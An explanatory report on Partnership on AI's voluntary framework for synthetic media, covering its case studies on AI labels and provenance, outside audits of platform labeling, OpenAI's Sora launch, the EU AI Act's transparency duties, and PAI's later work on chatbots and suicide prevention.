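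OpenAI also objected that the framework's practices 5 and 6 ask toolmakers to provide disclosure but don't discuss the drawbacks of each method. It found no guidance on who should get access to a detector, although Leibowicz and her co-authors had written about that problem in 2021.

Platforms then have to present such signals in a way users understand. In May 2024 Meta began labeling posts "Made with AI". According to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, the label also appeared on images with only minor AI edits, which surprised many of the people who posted them. Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The new label is less likely to be wrong, but it is also less informative because it covers both lightly retouched photographs and wholly invented scenes.

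Other second-round findings point to the same difficulty. In Partnership on AI's *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content*, an unnamed organization reports that most AI edits on a social media platform were cosmetic or artistic. A platform also found that many creators did not know they had used AI, which is a problem for tools such as TikTok's, which lets creators label their own posts. Many viewers took an AI label to mean the content was false.

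Even a well-placed label can fail to inform the audience. In February 2024, the party of Imran Khan, Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, released a video with an AI version of his voice and a label on screen. PAI pointed out that the label was in English while the speech was in Urdu, and that anyone who only listened would miss it.

Microsoft and its professional network LinkedIn tried to give users more detail about media. LinkedIn puts a small C2PA tag on images, and users can tap it for information about where the image came from, according to MediaPost's *LinkedIn Begins Labeling AI-Generated Content*. A C2PA record contains far more technical detail than most people want. Partnership on AI's *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media* says engineers had to decide which parts would help, and that subtle changes in wording could alter how users understood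 them.

Partnership on AI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure* describes two side effects of labeling that Google's user research raised. The implied authenticity effect is the tendency to assume that unlabeled content is genuine once some content carries AI labels. The liar's dividend is the advantage a dishonest person gains from public awareness of fakes, because someone caught on a genuine recording can claim that AI made it.

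Deciding how prominent labels should be is hard because labels that catch only some fakes may make the remaining fakes more believable, while constant warnings about AI could make people doubt genuine footage. Google recommends prominent labels where deceptive content carries a high risk of harm. It also gives users other information for judging an image, such as its source, its age and where else it has appeared. According to Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, Google believes a simple "AI or not" label is sometimes worse than no help, because it can make people worse at judging what to trust.

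American courts have some experience with the liar's dividend. Since the arrival of Photoshop, defendants charged over child sexual abuse material have been able to claim that real images were computer-generated. In the Stanford HAI case study, *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt (2024) report that this defense routinely failed before generative AI because prosecutors could prove the images were real. They expect courts to keep asking for evidence that an image is fake, even though the claim is now more plausible. Social media has no rules of evidence, so the courts' record offers limited reassurance there.

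### Where labels reach their limit

Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt chose child sexual abuse material because labels cannot prevent its central harm. Making sexual images of a child causes harm even if nobody is deceived, whereas a fake campaign speech does most of its harm when viewers believe it. In February 2024, students at a Beverly Hills middle school made and shared fake nude images of 16 classmates. A label might have reduced the damage to the victims' reputations, but they would still have been violated.

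The people who make this material also have little reason to label it, and those who use open models can remove the code that adds a watermark. Labels are more useful to investigators. The American tip line for such material receives tens of millions of reports a year, and knowing that an image shows no real child lets investigators focus on children who need rescue. But if investigators rely on labels, an offender could delay the search for a victim by putting a false AI label on a real photograph.

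Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt therefore want toolmakers to prevent the images by removing abuse material from training data and blocking sexual images of children. Thorn reached a similar conclusion after studying Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model that no supporter built. It found that even a well-intentioned toolmaker's training data can contain abuse material, and that others can adapt a finished model to produce more. Thorn asked the sites that host such models to take them down. The framework's practices for toolmakers do not mention cleaning training data.

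Code for Africa's case study covers an advertisement that South Africa's leading opposition party released in May 2024, weeks before the general election. The advertisement included an AI-generated image of the national flag burning, and the president called it treasonous. Code for Africa argued for full disclosure of AI-generated content, and PAI suggested that a label could have reduced the backlash and kept attention on the party's message.

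A label probably would not have prevented the backlash. It would have told viewers that no one had burned a real flag, but many may have objected to the party's choice of image, however it was made. PAI attributed the backlash to the burning flag in its summary of the case, but to the lack of disclosure in a later article.

### How far self-written cases can be trusted

The case studies are most useful as records of the organizations' reasoning. Outsiders rarely learn why a broadcaster rejected a tool or why an AI company withdrew one, and other organizations with the same problem can learn from those reasons.

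The case studies are much weaker evidence that the framework improves conduct. Supporters chose their own examples, and few organizations would volunteer one in which they had ignored the practices. The case studies also don't show what the organizations would have done without joining. CBC said that the principles it applied came entirely from its existing journalistic standards, which were stricter than the framework. Evidence about audiences is also uneven. Google and Meta drew on research or feedback from users, while the BBC had not yet measured viewers' reactions.

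Leibowicz and Cardona compare the collection to case law. Unlike courts, which resolve conflicts between decisions, PAI did not say whether other newsrooms should follow the BBC or CBC. Leibowicz and Cardona concede that voluntary commitments alone will not get enough organizations to document their difficult decisions. PAI later called the 18 cases a "limited sample".

### From labeling AI to giving context for all media

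PAI drew three sets of advice from the cases. Leibowicz and Cardona identified seven best practices in the first round. Partnership on AI's *Towards Responsible AI Content* added five policy recommendations in November 2024. Leibowicz and Cardona's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) grouped their advice from all 18 cases into seven themes. The table arranges the advice by subject and keeps PAI's numbering.

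| Subject | Best practices, March 2024 | Recommendations, November 2024 | Themes, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and provenance | Build in indirect disclosure (3); label creative work, but with particular care (5) | Define which AI uses are material (1); give context whether or not AI was used (2); standardize the details and symbols (3) | Give context, not just yes-or-no labels (2); show where all media came from (6) |
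| Consent | Seek it for real people's likenesses, even if the subject cannot give it (6); for satire, weigh power, public status and possible harm (7) | | Seek it even for publicly available data (7) |
| Preventing harm | Toolmakers and creators should moderate too (1) | Combine labels with other safeguards (5) | Put high-risk content first (4) |
| Public education | Labels depend on it (4) | Fund and coordinate it (4) | Start it before labels appear (3) |
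| Organizations' own policies | Document gray-area decisions (2) | | Hire staff and do research (1); publish a policy and follow it (5) |

The largest change concerns labels. In March 2024, PAI wanted labels even on creative work. Respeecher, the voice-cloning company, had warned that an obvious label could spoil a film's illusion. Leibowicz and Cardona replied that filmmakers could make disclosure part of the work, as the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* did with halos above people whose faces it had altered.

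By November, PAI doubted that labeling content as "AI" was useful. Meta expected AI to play some part in most online content soon, and people learn very little from a label that appears on nearly everything. PAI proposed separating material edits, which change what the content means, from immaterial ones such as color correction and noise removal. Whether an edit is material still depends on context. For example, color correction is usually harmless, but not when it is used to change a politician's skin color.

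Since no list of edits could settle every case, PAI recommended attaching provenance information to all media and letting viewers judge for themselves. This keeps a few companies from deciding which edits matter. Provenance information also helps show that genuine footage is real. Partnership on AI's *How Truepic used disclosures to help authenticate cultural heritage imagery* describes Truepic's project with Microsoft, which used authenticated images to document more than 500 attacks in Ukraine, partly to support prosecutors.

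The June 2025 advice still recommends labels, with prominent ones for high-risk content and subtle indicators for the rest. It goes further than the original framework by recommending that organizations audit themselves and consider outside verification for high-stakes uses.

Context takes more effort for the audience to use than a label, because people have to notice it, open it and understand it. The provenance record also has to remain intact when the content is uploaded. A plain AI label is easier for a regulator to check, and European policy has kept it. In July 2026, Meta said it would sign the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content, which requires specific labels, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI disclosure pact will reel in AI slop*.

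## Whether a voluntary framework changes what companies do

The Partnership on AI (PAI) never planned to check whether supporters followed the 20 practices. The terms in *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) rule out audits and certification and include no penalty for ignoring the practices. Supporters agreed to take part in discussions with one another and to contribute a case example or analysis every year. PAI planned to review the framework yearly, and its AI and Media Integrity Steering Committee could call for a review at any time. On the framework's website, PAI compares the document to a constitution rather than a set of laws.

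### What became of the yearly promises

On a yearly schedule, the ten organizations that joined at the launch would have had to submit 30 cases in total by February 2026. PAI's collection has ten from them, all from March 2024. A second one from OpenAI or TikTok could have shown whether the company still did what it had described in its first case.

There is even less evidence of the yearly review. PAI promises on the framework's website that it "will revise the Framework each year", and it has updated the site since receiving the last of the 18 cases, but the practices there are still those of 2023. PAI may have reviewed them and decided not to change them.

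PAI published its newer advice separately, in the recommendations of November 2024 and June 2025. Organizations that signed up to the 2023 text never agreed to this later advice, some of which is considerably stricter. In June 2025, for example, Leibowicz and Cardona asked companies to publish regular compliance reports and set up appeals procedures. They also advised toolmakers and distributors to review their policies every quarter, much more often than PAI has reviewed its own framework.

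### What participants told Leibowicz

Leibowicz studied the effort herself while working on a doctorate at the University of Oxford. For *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025), she interviewed 23 people for an hour each. A later version appeared in the journal *Policy & Internet* (Leibowicz, 2026), but the details here come from the 2025 preprint.

Thirteen of the interviewees worked for organizations that had taken part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, the framework or both: seven in industry, three in media and three in civil society. The other ten were policymakers, six from North America and four from Europe, whom Leibowicz included partly because they might be more critical of PAI. She based her questions on a review of her own experience with the two projects. She then tagged passages in the transcripts and grouped the tags into themes.

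Participants disagreed about voluntary rules. One of the harshest critics, an industry participant who had worked on voluntary commitments, called them "not effective at motivating action of any kind". A policymaker said companies love guidelines from NIST, the American standards agency, because they can claim to comply while nobody enforces anything. Another industry participant defended voluntary guidance as a first step toward agreement, which could produce ideas for legislation. Leibowicz concluded that such guidance has to come before regulation and inform it, and many of her interviewees stressed that it could not replace regulation.

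Participants repeatedly brought up money. One media participant said that platforms and broadcasters guard every square inch of the screen, which makes it hard to agree on a shared label. A civil society participant thought PAI had a financial interest in keeping Facebook happy, but also enough distance to be useful, since PAI would lose its purpose if it did too much for industry. Several people said that trust between individuals helped. It grew through early and repeated conversations in which people could go beyond their employers' official positions. Building that trust has become harder since ChatGPT's release in 2022, because governments and the press now expect quick answers.

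The interviewees largely agreed with the advice on labels that PAI drew from the case studies. They wanted to tell audiences how someone had made or changed a picture, because audiences cannot tell from the word "AI" whether the picture is misleading. One suggested a "recipe" that lists every step, whether or not it involved AI. But the interviewees also knew of research showing that audiences have little interest in such details and want to know whether something is real or fake. Label designers prefer not to make that judgment.

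Leibowicz also asked whether synthetic media did more harm than good. Ten people said it did, and eight declined to choose or found the question unhelpful. The preprint reports that four saw a net benefit, but its breakdown by sector adds up to five. Five is probably right, since it brings the total to 23.

Leibowicz led both projects she studied, works full time at PAI and knew several of the interviewees professionally. She discloses all this and says that she did the research in her own time, without editorial oversight from PAI. The sample is also a limitation, because people who join PAI's projects probably already believe in that kind of work, and several of those she approached declined because of constraints from their employers. Still, some participants bluntly criticized voluntary rules to someone who had spent years writing them, so they evidently felt able to speak freely. The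 study is good evidence of what insiders think, but it did not measure their companies' behavior.

### Access Now's resignation and the case against voluntary codes

The digital rights organization Access Now left PAI in October 2020, after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that it had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wrote that groups like itself had a shrinking role in PAI. Part of the dispute was about aims, since Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and PAI had taken no position on whether anyone should use the technology.

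Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* that changing industry practice takes time and that PAI had been running programs for only two years. She cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in the Deepfake Detection Challenge as an example of progress. This is weak evidence of influence, because Facebook funded the contest and built its dataset. Lyons also mentioned work on fairness and transparency but would not name the companies involved. The framework, which came more than two years later, improved on this because its supporters are public and each case study names an organization.

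A broader objection is that voluntary codes can delay laws, because a company that has signed one can tell legislators it is already dealing with the problem. PAI presented the framework as a complement to regulation and deliberately limited policymakers' role in drafting it. California and the European Union have since passed binding rules on AI transparency, so voluntary codes did not prevent legislation there. It is much harder to establish whether they delayed or weakened those rules.

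### What outside tests found

Journalists have done some of the checking that PAI ruled out. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave users any notice, which said "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI and appeared in a description that they had to click to see.

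The same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported a much larger audit. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators. TikTok labeled videos from its own tool but no other AI videos. Meta, TikTok and Pinterest did not dispute the findings and said labeling was still a work in progress.

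Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives these results:

| Platform | Is its owner a supporter of the framework? | Share of AI posts labeled |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes (Microsoft) | 67% |
| Pinterest | No | 67% |
| YouTube | Yes (Google) | About 50% |
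| TikTok | Yes | About 33% |
| Instagram | Yes (Meta) | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. But Pinterest, the only one of the five whose owner has not joined the framework, had the best rate in the first audit and tied for the best in the second. One non-supporter is too few for a firm comparison, but these results provide no evidence that supporters label more than other companies.

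Some failures came from poor coordination. Meta's generator marked its images with a metadata field from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, and did not appear to add C2PA records. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that Instagram recognized some of these images as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta could therefore say that it had made the effort at indirect disclosure described in practice 6, even though other platforms did not recognize the signal.

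It is also unclear how many of these failures violated the framework, since practice 12 covers only media that platforms "confidently detect" and no practice clearly requires platforms to keep credentials. Yet these were easy cases, because mainstream tools made the content and nobody was trying to hide its origin.

After the first audit, Leibowicz called for measures beyond the framework's terms. She told Indicator that "we need rigorous verification" and that companies should explain specific technical obstacles instead of using complexity as "a shield for inaction". David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI transparency law, said after the second audit that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

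### Sora as a test of a supporter's conduct

OpenAI had supported the framework for two and a half years when it launched Sora, an app that combined an AI video generator with a social feed, on September 30, 2025. The app made OpenAI both a builder and a distributor. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the company promised that every video would carry C2PA metadata and, at launch, a visible watermark. It also kept internal tools for tracing videos back to Sora.

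These measures fit the framework's practices on disclosure, but they had gaps. The Washington Post found that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the watermark nor the metadata, and that customers on the most expensive plan could download some videos without a watermark. OpenAI's *Sora 2*, the technical document published with the model, had limited the promise to the company's own products. Other companies soon offered services that removed the watermark. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* said only that "many outputs" carried a visible watermark.

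The metadata was also easy to lose. A LessWrong forum post, *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, disputed the claim that all Sora videos carried it. The Washington Post's clip did, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that right-clicking a video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it. When The Decoder gave ChatGPT a clip that still had its credentials, the chatbot wrongly said it had none.

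OpenAI's record on consent was worse. Living users could decide who could use their likeness, but people also made videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. AP (2026) reports that OpenAI cracked down on videos of public figures only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's website, argues that this approach left families to search the internet for misuse and ask for its removal.

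The 2023 practices do not mention the dead, but three months before Sora's launch, Leibowicz and Cardona recommended in later PAI advice that toolmakers and creators consult relatives or estates about the likenesses of people who have died. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by following that advice.

By March 2026, OpenAI had taken steps to block public figures who had not opted in. It also required anyone who uploaded a photograph of another person to attest that the person had consented, but relied on the user's word. The next day it announced it would close the app, which went offline on April 26. AP quotes no explanation from OpenAI, so the closure is poor evidence of either responsible conduct or failed safeguards.

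### What the framework caused

Much of what the framework's supporters do is consistent with it but may have other causes. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sit on C2PA's steering committee, and TikTok is a member. Google, OpenAI and other companies also made commitments to the White House in 2023 to help users recognize AI-generated content. They could also foresee European regulation. When one of these companies adds metadata to its images, any of these factors could explain it.

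In PAI's summary of all 18 cases, Leibowicz and Cardona credit the framework with helping a dating app get better at authenticating profiles and helping a newsroom better understand how AI risks fit its existing standards. The summary gives no before-and-after figures, and in its own case study, CBC traced its principles to rules it already had. More convincing evidence would be a company reversing a decision after consulting the framework, or supporters changing their conduct in a way that similar companies did not.

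The case studies themselves are the clearest effect, because supporters had to write them.

### NIST, the EU and the arrival of law

PAI also claims to have influenced public policy. Its *AI & Human Connection* states that policymakers and advocates cite the framework "from NIST to the EU AI Act", but does not specify which documents or passages. Even a confirmed citation would show only that officials knew of the framework. The European Commission had proposed a duty to disclose deepfakes in April 2021, almost two years before PAI published its practices, and PAI says that it considered the framework alongside the EU's AI Act. The law therefore had at least some influence on the framework. NIST's guidance is voluntary too, so a citation there would not make the practices any more enforceable.

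The transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems, must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that machines can detect them. Deployers, which use such systems professionally, must tell audiences when they publish a deepfake. If the work is evidently artistic or satirical, they may do so in a way that does not spoil it. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describes such rules as a bargain in which companies remain fairly free to build general-purpose tools but must invest in transparency.

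These duties resemble practices 6, 11 and 15, with "must" in place of "best efforts". But Article 50 does not directly cover platforms that only host other people's posts, where many of the failures in the audits occurred. A California law signed in October 2025 addresses that gap by requiring large platforms to show users any available information about whether content is AI-generated.

The European rules gave providers extra time, until December 2, 2026, to make their content detectable, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. The 82 companies that signed the relevant section of the EU's code of practice also agreed to offer a public detector. California's AI Transparency Act requires one from any provider with at least a million users, and that requirement applied immediately from August 2.

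Indicator and WITNESS, itself a supporter of the framework, looked for these detectors within two weeks of the August deadline. They examined 13 companies, including framework supporters Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Synthesia and TikTok. Seven appeared to have no public detector, an apparent breach of the law. Only one of the six detectors they found recognized every test image from its own company's generator. It was too early to judge how companies would respond to enforcement, but the results suggest that legal duties need outside testing as much as voluntary commitments do.

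### From synthetic media to chatbots

PAI has widened the program that produced the framework. In 2025, its *How Can AI Fortify Informed and Connected Communities?* announced a new area of work called AI and Human Connection, on the grounds that people increasingly get information from chatbots and form relationships with them. PAI also planned a new steering committee, partly to promote the framework's use with newer technologies, with experts from Thorn, CBC, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute.

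Leibowicz is now PAI's Director of AI, Trust, and Society (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026). She and Emily Saltz, a researcher who had worked with her on labels for manipulated media, wrote *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for a two-day workshop that PAI held at OpenAI's office in March 2026. Staff from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI met mental health specialists and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They discussed whether a chatbot should keep talking to a user in crisis, and when it should do more than provide a hotline number.

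The workshop is the starting point for guidance on how general-purpose chatbots should respond to people in a mental health crisis. PAI is modeling the guidance on its synthetic media framework and plans to release a first version in late 2026, invite public comments and publish a final version in 2027.

PAI now puts more emphasis on outside checks than it did in 2023. Its *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* argues that companies' internal validation cannot substitute for independent oversight. But when PAI announced its chatbot program in 2025, it planned for companies to adopt the guidance much as they had adopted the synthetic media framework, which relied on supporters' accounts of their own conduct.
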